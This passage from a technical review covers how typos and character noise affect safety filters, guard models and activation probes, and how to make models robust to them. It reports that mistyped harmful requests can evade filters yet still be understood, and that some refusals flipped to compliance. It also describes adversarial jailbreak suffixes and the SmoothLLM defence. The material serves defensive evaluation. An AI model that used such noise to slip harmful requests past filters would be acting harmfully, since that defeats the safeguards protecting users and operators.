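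Most texts in this test are answers written by language models, with errors added afterwards. A filter on a model's output would rarely receive such text, because models don't normally make typing errors. The results show more about how filters handle damaged Polish in general than about how they handle mistyped requests from users.

Tan and colleagues made five noisy copies of each text in a test set of Singlish, the mixture of English, Chinese, Malay and Tamil that people speak in Singapore. They randomly changed capitals, punctuation and spelling but don't state a typo rate. F1 (out of 100) fell from 64.0 to 52.2 for OpenAI's moderation service and from 87.1 to 85.6 for their own LionGuard 2. It rose from 58.4 to 64.2 for the earlier LionGuard 1. A filter that blocks more of everything can gain F1 when a test set has many harmful texts, so the rise doesn't show that noise made LionGuard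 1 better at telling harmful texts from harmless ones.

LionGuard 2 has only 0.85 million parameters of its own, but it works on embeddings (numerical representations of text) from a much larger OpenAI model. Its small loss is consistent with the idea that a small filter can tolerate misspellings if a capable model processes the text first. However, Tan and colleagues were testing their own filter.

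Oblakov and colleagues report both error rates. They altered Russian requests in eight ways, including random capitals, inserted symbols, transliteration into Latin letters and typing with the wrong keyboard layout. None of the eight is a keyboard-adjacent typo. The table shows seven of the 15 guard models.

| Guard model | Parameters | Misses, clean | Misses, altered | False alarms, clean | False alarms, altered |
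|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiveTraceGuard-Pro | 0.6 billion | 5% | 13% | 2% | 13% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.6 billion | 14% | 21% | 7% | 12% |
| Qwen3Guard | 8 billion | 8% | 15% | 3% | 5% |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 0.6 billion | 12% | 31% | 3% | 5% |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 8 billion | 10% | 21% | 3% | 3% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 8 billion | 43% | 38% | 2% | 8% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12 billion | 38% | 16% | 7% | 24% |

Misses increased for 12 of the 15 models and decreased for the other three, all versions of Llama Guard. The comparison is fair for misses because the altered requests are versions of the same 345 harmful ones, but it is less fair for false alarms because the clean set contains 3,784 harmless requests that have no altered version.

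The larger model missed fewer requests in both families, but it was less affected by the alterations only in YuFeng-XGuard. Altering the text raised the miss rate by seven points for both the small and large Qwen3Guard, compared with 19 points for the small YuFeng-XGuard and 11 for the large one. An operator can't assume that a larger version of the same filter will be less sensitive to altered text.

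F1 would be very misleading here. Although the larger Qwen3Guard's misses nearly doubled, its F1 rose from 0.80 on clean requests to 0.89 on altered ones because harmful requests made up 43% of the altered set but only 8% of the clean one.

Oblakov and colleagues developed HiveTraceGuard-Pro, wrote the Russian test set and trained their model on five of the eight kinds of alteration, so the test doesn't independently compare their model with the others. They also ran each model only once.

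### Tests with adjacent-key typos

David and colleagues ran the closest thing to a test of safety filters on keyboard-adjacent typos. They trained five probes to detect malicious messages from the internal activity of Llama 3.1 8B, and tested them on mistyped messages. In one condition, they put an adjacent-key typo in every second word and changed nothing else. In another, they made about three mixed errors per message, mostly near the end. The table shows how many percentage points each probe's detection rate fell, with the false alarm rate held at 1%.

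| Part of the message the probe uses | Mixed errors, mostly near the end | Adjacent-key typo in every second word |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | 12.0 | 6.9 |
| Last 16 tokens, averaged | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| All tokens, averaged | 0.3 | 16.8 |
| All tokens, weighted by importance | 0.5 | 3.8 |
| All tokens, strongest signals only | 0.5 | 3.9 |

The position of a typo matters as much as the number of typos. A typo strongly changes the model's internal activity at the affected token, but the effect falls below 15% of its original size within about ten tokens. A probe that uses only the last token is therefore vulnerable to typos near the end of a message, while one that averages over the whole message can still work with a few typos but not with dozens. Testing only long messages with typos at the beginning could make a last-token probe look far safer than it is.

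People also normally make far fewer errors than one in every two words, so the right-hand column is a stress test. The results can't show whether the keyboard layout mattered, because there was no comparison with arbitrary wrong letters. Hu and colleagues ran that comparison for ordinary questions, but no published evaluation appears to have isolated the effect of key adjacency on a safety filter.

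Testing the probe on an unfamiliar source of messages reduced detection much more than typos did. The probe that uses the last token detected 97.4% of malicious messages when its training data included messages from the same sources. David and colleagues then left one source at a time out of the training data and tested the probe on that source. Across the seven sources with both malicious and harmless messages, the probe detected an average of 38.9% of malicious messages in clean text, and the mixed errors lowered this by another 3.5 points. Anyone choosing a filter should first check that it works on clean messages like their own.

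To study refusals, the same researchers gave three models with roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters clean and mistyped versions of 50 harmful requests, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 compare the replies. With adjacent-key typos in every second word, the models interpreted the request correctly in 86% to 98% of cases. Typos that considerably reduced some probes' detection therefore left most requests understandable to the models. This should concern operators, because a harmful request may escape detection and still be understood. The evidence is indirect, though, because the probe results come from a much larger and more varied set of messages.

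Across both typo conditions, the decision to refuse or comply changed in 27 of 294 pairs. In 15 pairs, the model refused the clean request and complied with the mistyped one, mainly when every second word had a typo. In the other 12, the mistyped request got the more cautious reply. This 15-to-12 split is no evidence that typos weaken refusals overall. Some of the changes might have occurred without typos, since a model's reply can vary even when the request is identical.

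### Whether typos block harmless messages

The best like-for-like evidence that damaged text causes false alarms comes from HiveTraceGuard-Pro. The model wrongly flagged 5.3% of 450 harmless Russian requests, and 13.9% after Oblakov and colleagues altered those same requests. The rate was highest, at 26.2%, for text typed with the wrong keyboard layout. That error replaces nearly every letter, so messages with one or two typos should cause far fewer false alarms.

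A filter can learn to treat damaged text as suspicious if most of the damaged examples in its training data are harmful. Llama Guard 4 seems to have this tendency, because on altered text it caught more harmful requests but also blocked more harmless ones. Oblakov and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by adding altered versions of both harmful and harmless examples to their training data. They still found repeatedly that changes which helped the model catch altered harmful requests made it block more altered harmless ones, while changes that reduced this overblocking made it miss more of the harmful ones.

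*SinoGlyphBench* (2026) found a similar pattern in Chinese text. It replaced characters with look-alikes and tested 12 language models as moderators. Accuracy fell by an average of 6.1 points, and both misses and false alarms rose. However, people usually substitute look-alike characters deliberately, so these results are a poor guide to the effects of accidental typos.

David and colleagues adjusted the threshold to keep the false alarm rate at 1% on mistyped text as well, so their tests can't show an increase in false alarms. An operator who sets a threshold on clean messages and keeps it may get a different rate. With the mixed errors, the average score of harmless messages rose slightly for every probe, which suggests that some would cross an unchanged threshold.

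Measuring false alarms reliably takes many harmless messages. In the Polish test, which had 200 safe texts, a rise from 2% to 3% would mean two more blocked texts, which could easily be chance. With 10,000 messages, the same rise would mean 100 more, which is much less likely to be chance. Harmless messages about sensitive subjects, such as medicines or the history of a war, are especially useful because a filter is most likely to mistake them for harmful ones.

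### Random errors as a defence

Some attacks add a string of odd characters to a harmful request to make the model comply. *SmoothLLM* (2023) found that these strings are fragile. Inserting random characters amounting to 10% of the string's length, or changing a continuous stretch of that size, reduced the attack's success rate to below 1%. The paper therefore proposed adding character errors on purpose, in four steps:

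1. The program makes several copies of the user's message.
2. It changes a share of the characters in each copy at random.
3. The model answers every copy, and a separate check decides which answers show a successful attack.
4. The program returns an answer that agrees with the majority.

According to *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (2025), the method draws replacement characters from a whole alphabet with equal probability, so the errors aren't keyboard-adjacent typos. The final answer also depends on the check in the third step, which has to recognise a successful attack.

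Suppose the random changes defeat the attack in each copy with probability α, independently of the other copies. With an odd number of copies N, the chance that the majority vote defeats the attack is

Σ C(N, t) × α^t × (1 − α)^(N − t), for t from (N + 1)/2 to N

where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. If α is 80%, the defence works 94% of the time with five copies and 99% with eleven. If α is only 40%, five copies lower the success rate to 32%. Voting makes the defence more reliable only if the random changes defeat the attack more than half of the time.

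The original guarantee assumes that an attack always fails once a certain number of its characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) makes the weaker assumption that such an attack still succeeds with some small probability ε. The original guarantee is the special case in which ε is zero. The new guarantee still assumes that the attacker can't see the random changes or adapt to them, so it doesn't cover attacks designed to survive them.

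*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) presents SmoothLLM as a wrapper for any language model, but the defence exploits the fragility of the strings that attacks add to a request. A harmful request in plain language has no such string, and both people and models can often still understand it with several letters wrong. SmoothLLM's results are therefore not evidence that typos make a model safer in general. When David and colleagues added errors, the refusals they recorded changed in both directions.

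The defence also damages ordinary users' harmless questions, because it can't detect which messages contain attacks. Changing 10% of characters damages about 41% of five-letter words, far more than the small open models in Hu and colleagues' test could handle. Stronger models may do better, but an operator would need to measure how much worse the answers to harmless questions become and pay for several answers to each question.

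## Making models and filters robust to typos

A developer can correct the text before the model receives it, train the model on text with errors, build a model that reads letters instead of tokens, or let the model reason before it answers. Correction is the natural first choice because it leaves the model unchanged.

### Correcting the text first

In *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019) put a word recogniser in front of a classifier that labels film reviews positive or negative. The recogniser is a small neural network that reads a whole sentence and outputs a correctly spelled word for each word. Its input for each word is the first letter, the last letter and the set of letters in between, without their order. "Noise" and "niose" therefore produce the same input, but "noide" produces a different one because it has a D in place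 of the S. The network uses the rest of the sentence to choose between possible words.

Pruthi and colleagues trained the recogniser to restore reviews in which they had swapped, dropped or added letters, or replaced letters with ones from adjacent keys. This training needs no labels, and one recogniser can be used with several classifiers. But the recogniser's vocabulary is only 10,000 words, so it often can't identify a word. The researchers tried leaving such words as typed, passing them to a second recogniser trained on a larger collection of reviews, and replacing them with "a", which carries no sentiment.

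A search program tested the defence against worst-case typos by trying every permitted typo in a review until the classifier's label changed. It altered only the inner letters of words with at least four letters, and it skipped very common words. To add a second typo, it kept the most harmful first one and searched again. In a check of 50 reviews that had fooled the classifier, 48 still expressed the original sentiment.

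The table shows accuracy in percent for a classifier built on BERT.

| Defence | Clean | One adjacent-key typo | Two adjacent-key typos | One typo of any type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3 | 54.3 | 34.9 | 45.8 |
| Training on random typos | 90.2 | 57.7 | 32.4 | 41.0 |
| Training on harmful typos | 89.6 | 60.1 | 36.6 | 47.0 |
| Spelling checker (After the Deadline) | 89.0 | 80.0 | 75.0 | 67.0 |
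| Recogniser, unknown words left as typed | 89.8 | 75.3 | 70.3 | 68.0 |
| Recogniser, second recogniser for unknown words | 89.3 | 77.5 | 74.4 | 73.0 |
| Recogniser, unknown words become "a" | 88.3 | 78.8 | 76.8 | 75.0 |

One well-chosen typo halved the classifier's accuracy, and the best version of the recogniser recovered about two thirds of the loss. When the search could use only adjacent-key typos, the spelling checker did about as well as the recogniser. The recogniser did better mainly on missing letters, where it reached 81.1%, compared with 73.0% for the spelling checker. A developer mainly concerned with adjacent-key typos could therefore start with an existing spelling checker.

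The recogniser that corrected words most accurately was not the one that protected the classifier best. With a second recogniser for unknown words, it got 6.9% of words wrong in a test with random errors. With "a" for unknown words, it got 10.6% wrong, yet the classifier withstood the search slightly better. Pruthi and colleagues explain this with a measure they call sensitivity:

sensitivity = different inputs that reach the classifier / typos tried

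The inner letters of "noise" allow 14 adjacent-key typos. If the recogniser restores "noise" from 12 of them and leaves the two it fails on as typed, the classifier can receive three different words, for a sensitivity of 3/14, or 21%. If the recogniser replaces those two with "a" instead, the classifier can receive only two different words, so the sensitivity falls to 14% and an attacker has fewer inputs to choose from. For adjacent-key typos and a classifier that reads word fragments, Pruthi and colleagues measured a sensitivity of 26.9% when the recogniser left unknown words as typed and 7.2% when it replaced them with "a".

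### What correction can damage

Replacing unknown words with "a" suits film reviews because most words in a review don't determine its sentiment. It would be a poor choice for questions to a language model. "Can I take ibuprofen with alcohol?" would become "Can I take a with alcohol?" if "ibuprofen" weren't in the recogniser's vocabulary.

Names cause a similar problem. Pruthi and colleagues also tested their defence on a classifier that decided whether two sentences meant the same thing, using 200 pairs. The defence lowered accuracy on clean text from 89.0% to 84.0% because the recogniser replaced correctly spelled names. Leaving unknown words as typed avoided that loss, and accuracy after one worst-case typo was still 84.5%, compared with 60.0% without a defence.

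Code can contain strings that look like typos but should not be corrected. If a programmer asks why "pritn(total)" produces an error, a corrector that changes "pritn" to "print" removes the bug from the question. It may also change the variable name "lst" to "list", which already has a meaning in Python. A developer can exempt text that users have marked as code, but people often paste code without marking it.

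A corrector that learned only standard spelling may change dialect words. The Scots word "bairn", meaning child, is one letter away from "barn", so the corrector could turn "The bairn has a fever" into "The barn has a fever". Speakers of the dialect would get worse answers even though they made no mistake, and an average score over mostly standard English would hide the problem.

A safety filter can check a corrected copy while the main model receives the original, so that corrections don't spoil the answer. But if the corrector turns an unfamiliar slang word for a drug into a harmless word, the filter may approve a request that the model can still interpret. Checking both versions and blocking the message if either is flagged would reduce this risk but cause more false alarms. If each check wrongly blocks 2% of harmless messages, the two together will block between 2% and 4%. Pruthi and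 colleagues didn't test safety filters, so the size of the benefit for filters is unknown.

### Training on mistyped text

Noise training adds errors to the training text, whereas SmoothLLM adds them to the user's message. The trained model processes each message once, as the user typed it, so the defence needs no extra computation per message.

In 2017, Belinkov and Bisk found that training a translation system on keyboard typos alone did not improve its handling of natural errors. Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues got a much better result with a milder and more varied mixture of errors in *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (2019). They left 60% of the tokens clean and gave 10% each a missing letter, an extra letter, a wrong letter or a swap, drawing new errors on each pass through the training text. The wrong letters came from anywhere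 in the alphabet, so adjacent-key typos made up only a small part of the mixture.

They then tested the system on natural errors from Wikipedia's edit history (French and German) and corrected essays (Czech). The table shows BLEU scores for translation into English. In the last two columns, every word with a known misspelling is replaced by one, which changes between a quarter and a half of all tokens.

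| From | Clean text, ordinary training | Clean text, noise training | Natural errors, ordinary training | Natural errors, noise training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 34.20 | 33.53 | 12.49 | 23.34 |
| French | 39.61 | 39.94 | 11.48 | 19.43 |
| Czech | 27.48 | 27.09 | 16.64 | 18.91 |

Noise training recovered half of the loss in German, 28% in French and 21% in Czech, and changed the clean scores by less than a point. The gain is much smaller at ordinary error rates. In German, noise training added 3.4 points when 9.7% of the tokens had natural errors and 0.2 points when 2.4% did. It lowered the score on clean text by 0.7 points, so a service whose users rarely make mistakes might gain nothing.

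Karpukhin and colleagues trained the German system on one type of error at a time, and then on all types but one, to find out which mattered.

| Errors in the training text | Score on natural errors |
|---|---|
| None | 12.49 |
| Wrong letters only | 11.99 |
| Swapped letters only | 14.04 |
| Extra letters only | 15.00 |
| Missing letters only | 17.39 |
| All four types | 23.34 |
| All except wrong letters | 20.23 |
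| All except missing letters | 14.96 |

Training on wrong letters alone didn't help, even though 90% of the tokens were clean. The 2017 experiment had the same result, but it damaged every word, so a shortage of clean text might have been to blame. The new result makes the type of error the better explanation. Karpukhin and colleagues suggest that missing and extra letters matter because they change the distances between the remaining letters, so the network has to learn to recognise letter patterns that have moved. A simpler reason is that missing letters are common in natural errors, making up about a third of the German ones that Belinkov and Bisk counted by hand.

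Training on wrong letters still helped, since leaving them out of the mixture lowered performance by three points. Developers should train on all four types of typing error, even if the test that prompted the work used only adjacent-key typos.

The mixture didn't help with text from the discussion site Reddit, where scores fell by 0.5 points in one direction and rose by 0.5 in the other. Karpukhin and colleagues point out that this text has few spelling errors. Its difficulties are mostly new words, slang and deliberate short forms such as "catho" for "catholique", which differ from the standard spelling by many letters.

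Li, Rei and Specia (2021), in *Visual Cues and Error Correction for Translation Robustness*, added a second task to noise training. Their system learned to translate a damaged English caption and, at the same time, to reproduce the caption without its errors. The training loss is

L = translation loss + λ × correction loss

where λ sets how much the correction task counts. Both tasks share the part of the network that reads the sentence, which encourages it to represent "noide" and "noise" alike. The errors were adjacent-key typos, words that sound the same and words with similar spellings. With up to ten damaged words per caption, the extra task raised the score for French translations from 49.4 to 55.0 on METEOR, a translation measure that runs from 0 to 100. With only one damaged word, it raised the score by 0.7. Training and test errors came from the same program, so these gains don't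 show how the method handles errors of other kinds.

Noise training is less effective against worst-case typos. When Pruthi and colleagues added reviews with random typos to the training data, accuracy under attack fell from 45.8% to 41.0%. Adding typos that had fooled the classifier, and repeating this as it improved, raised accuracy only to 47.0%. They found that the classifiers had learned to handle the training examples but not attacks on new words. The survey *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (2025) describes an approach that builds a harmful change to the input into the loss function instead of collecting misspelled examples.

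A developer who trains a safety filter on typos should include mistyped harmless messages as well as harmful ones, as Oblakov and colleagues did.

### Fine-tuning a language model

Most developers can't train a large language model from scratch, but they can fine-tune one. Hu and colleagues did this with Llama 3.1 8B. They collected the model's correct answers to clean questions, then trained it to give the same answers to altered versions of those questions. They trained only an adapter, a small set of weights added to the model. The table shows accuracy in percent on questions held back from training.

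| | Clean | Conversational speech | Prepared speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 60.9 | 57.2 | 60.2 |
| Larger adapter | 58.0 | 58.3 | 58.3 |
| Smaller adapter | 60.3 | 56.5 | 58.5 |

The larger adapter closed the accuracy gap between clean and conversational questions mostly by making the model worse at clean ones. The smaller adapter preserved accuracy on clean questions but didn't help with speech. Hu and colleagues conclude that lightweight fine-tuning can't remove the harm altered input causes.

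Their results support that conclusion only for questions phrased as speech, because none of the columns contains typing errors. A mistyped question keeps its structure and has a few damaged words, while a spoken version rearranges whole sentences. The translation experiments show that training an entire model can reduce the harm from misspellings. Whether a small adapter can do the same for typos in a large language model is still an open question, and testing this with Hu and colleagues' method would take little compute.

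Tao and colleagues measured how far a language model's output probabilities shift when a text contains errors, on a scale where 0 means no shift. Training on text with character errors reduced the shift from 0.30 to 0.17 at an error rate of 10%. Training on text with word-level errors reduced it by the same amount, so the benefit may be a general tolerance of damaged text rather than better spelling. A smaller shift doesn't guarantee more correct answers.

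### Varying how words are split

Tokenizers seldom split common words in clean text, so a model trained on that text rarely learns to connect a typo's fragments with the intended word. *BPE-Dropout* (Provilkov, Emelianenko and Voita, 2019) addresses this without using any misspellings. During training, the tokenizer randomly skips some merges, so the same word is split in different ways. After training, the tokenizer works normally.

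At each step, the program lists the merges it could make and drops each one with a probability of 10%. It performs the highest-ranked merge that remains, and it stops if none does. With the four merges of the toy tokenizer (n + o, i + s, is + e and no + ise), "noise" comes out as follows:

| Tokens | Share of the time |
|---|---|
| noise | 73% |
| no, ise | 8% |
| no, is, e | 9% |
| no, i, s, e | 9% |
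| Other splits | 1% |

A model trained this way has already seen three of the four tokens in "noide" (no, i and e) as parts of "noise", so it is more likely to recognise the typo.

Provilkov and colleagues tested translation systems on text in which about 10% of the words had a missing, extra or wrong letter. Varying how words were split raised the scores on this text by 1.6 to 2.3 BLEU points. Part of that gain also appeared on clean text, so the fairer measure is how much the misspellings lowered each system's score.

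| Translation | Loss with fixed splits | Loss with varied splits |
|---|---|---|
| English to German | 2.96 | 1.98 |
| German to English | 2.98 | 2.16 |
| English to French, 4 million training sentences | 3.08 | 1.72 |
| English to French, 16 million training sentences | 3.14 | 1.88 |

By this measure, the method removed between 28% and 44% of the harm. Translation took only about 3% longer, but training could take much longer. With 4 million English–French sentences, training needed 321,000 batches instead of 100,000 when the English side had varied splits, and 600,000 when both sides did. With 16 million sentences and varied splits only in English, it took no longer than usual.

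In *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, Steger, Li and colleagues (2026) applied related methods to language models. Splitting correctly spelled words at random places reduced the accuracy of a conventionally fine-tuned Llama model with about 1 billion parameters by 29.8%. Fine-tuning on random splits prevented most of this loss without lowering accuracy on normal text.

They also tried a method that takes less compute and leaves the model unchanged, which was to split the words in ten worked examples at the start of the prompt. On questions about the letters in words, this raised an 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on randomly split text from 72.3% to 80.7%. On six general question sets, the change ranged from a loss of 0.5 points to a gain of 3.9. Every letter in these tests was correct, so they isolate the effect of unusual tokens. A typo also removes information about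 the word, which practice with split words can't restore.

### Reading bytes instead of tokens

A model can avoid the problem of broken tokens by reading bytes, the units in which computers store text. ByT5, which Xue and colleagues introduced in a 2022 paper, has a vocabulary of the 256 possible bytes and three special symbols. An unaccented English letter takes one byte, so ByT5 receives "noise" and "noide" as five-byte sequences that differ in one place.

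The disadvantage of byte models is that their input sequences are longer. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) trained 14 models on 100 billion tokens each, which came to 100 gigabytes of text with ByT5's tokenizer and 452 gigabytes with Llama 3.2's. A byte model therefore has to process about 4.5 times as many tokens as a model with Llama 3.2's tokenizer to read the same text.

The Byte Latent Transformer, a later design by Pagnoni and colleagues, reduces the computation that byte-level models need by grouping bytes into patches. A small model predicts each next byte, and a new patch begins where the next byte is hard to predict. The large model then works on patches instead of single bytes, so predictable text takes fewer steps. The system still has access to every letter, but a typo can shift the patch boundaries because it makes the following letters harder to predict.

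*TokSuite* gives the cleanest comparison of tokenizers because its models have the same design, size (about 1 billion parameters) and starting weights. The models answered 40 easy English questions, such as the number of days in a week, and many altered versions of them. The table shows what share of its accuracy on the original questions each model lost on the altered ones. "Misspellings" includes phonetic spellings and common mistakes, while "noise" includes typos, scanning errors and spacing faults.

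| Tokenizer | Clean accuracy | Lost to misspellings | Lost to noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByT5 (bytes) | 90% | 6% | 14% |
| TokenMonster | 88% | 10% | 10% |
| Comma | 95% | 9% | 11% |
| GPT-2 | 95% | 8% | 14% |
| Llama 3.2 | 100% | 14% | 15% |
| Average of all 14 | 95% | 14% | 15% |

Bytes helped most with misspellings, where ByT5's tokenizer had the smallest loss of all. In the category that contains typos, it was close to average, and two token-based models in the table did better. With so few questions, differences of a point or two mean little, but there is no sign of the large advantage one might expect from reading letters directly. Altıntaş and colleagues attribute TokenMonster's robustness to its consistency, such as using the same token for a word whether or not a space comes before it.

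Reading bytes also doesn't show which word the writer meant when a misspelling produces another real word. Changing "week" to "weak" in "The number of days in a week is" made 6 of the 14 models fail.

Two projects from 2026 report clearer benefits from using bytes, though neither is a strong test of adjacent-key typos. *Adaptive Targeted Dynamic Chunking for Tokenization-Free Hierarchical Model* (2026) compares byte models that learn how to group bytes with a token-based Llama 3.2 model. Its new 1.3-billion-parameter byte model scored 39.7% on text in capital letters, compared with 29.6% for the Llama model. Capitalizing a sentence changes nearly every byte but leaves the words clear to a reader, so it is a different problem from a wrong letter.

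*Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) keeps the ordinary tokenizer but calculates each token's numerical representation from its bytes, so tokens with similar spelling start out similar. On 110 pairs of clean and mistyped prompts, typos changed this model's predictions less than a conventional model's on every overall measure. The tokenizer still split the mistyped words into the same extra pieces, so the method doesn't make the input any longer.

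Developers can also convert an existing model to read and write bytes instead of tokens. *One Byte, One Token* (2026) describes doing this with a 27-billion-parameter model, whose score on a set of Chinese tasks about the characters in a text rose from 54.4% to 64.0%. The converted model lost some of its knowledge about Chinese characters, and its answers contained two to four times as many bytes as the original's contained tokens. When both versions could reason before answering, the byte model scored 89.1% and the token model 87.8%, so reasoning gave the token model most of the benefit of bytes on these tasks. None of the tasks measured robustness to typos.

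Direct access to letters can even help an attacker. Pruthi and colleagues compared two small networks on film reviews, one that takes whole words as input and one that takes characters. A single worst-case adjacent-key typo lowered the word network's accuracy from 79.2% to 60.2% and the character network's from 70.3% to 40.8%. The word network, like the dictionary-based network that DeepWordBug attacked, responds the same way to most typos in a given word, while the character network responds differently to each one, so the attacker has more effects to choose from. Both networks were trained on only a few thousand reviews, and a large byte model trained on far more text may respond more consistently.

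### Letting the model reason

A thinking mode lets a model work out what a mistyped word should be before it answers. In Hu and colleagues' trial of Qwen3 8B, thinking greatly reduced the loss from typos and also raised the score on the unaltered problems from 78.7% to 88.4%. The table shows how many points the model lost to each kind of change on the 164 mathematics problems.

| Change to the question | Thinking off | Thinking on |
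|---|---|---|
| Adjacent-key typos | 6.8 | 1.8 |
| Arbitrary wrong letters | 7.3 | 0 |
| Fillers such as "um" added | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| Conversational speech | 6.4 | 5.5 |
| Prepared speech | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| Spoken version compressed into textbook style | 27.0 | 33.5 |

The loss from adjacent-key typos was 11 questions without thinking and 3 with it, but chance could account for a good part of that difference. If 7.5% of results flip without any typos, as in the main test, the gap between the two losses would typically vary by about five questions even if thinking had no effect. The similar result for arbitrary letters makes a real benefit more likely, but both comparisons use the same clean runs, so they aren't independent.

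Hu and colleagues argue that thinking helps when a question's original tokens remain and fails when they are gone. This fits badly with letter replacement, which changes the tokens of every word it affects. But their explanation could still hold for the question as a whole. If 4 words in a 41-word question contain typos, about 90% of the original tokens survive, compared with 52.1% in the compressed version. The model could then use the ample intact text to work out the damaged words.

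An experiment could test this explanation by putting an adjacent-key typo in about half of the words, which would leave roughly as many tokens intact as in the compressed questions. If thinking still recovered most of the loss, token survival couldn't be what matters, and the letters left in each mistyped word would be the better explanation. If thinking stopped helping, Hu and colleagues' account would look stronger. They varied the share of mistyped words only with thinking off, so the answer isn't known.

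The benefit also may not extend to other models, since GPT-5.4's thinking mode did badly in the small test in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*. Developers should measure the effect on the model they plan to use.

Thinking makes answers slower and more expensive because the model generates the reasoning as well as the answer. Hu and colleagues switched thinking off for their main tests, which allowed 256 to 512 tokens per answer, because Qwen3's reasoning used up the entire allowance and left no answer to grade.

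The delay from reasoning is a bigger problem for an input filter, so a developer may turn on reasoning only in the main model. The model might then decode more of the mistyped requests that the filter misses, but it might also refuse more of them.
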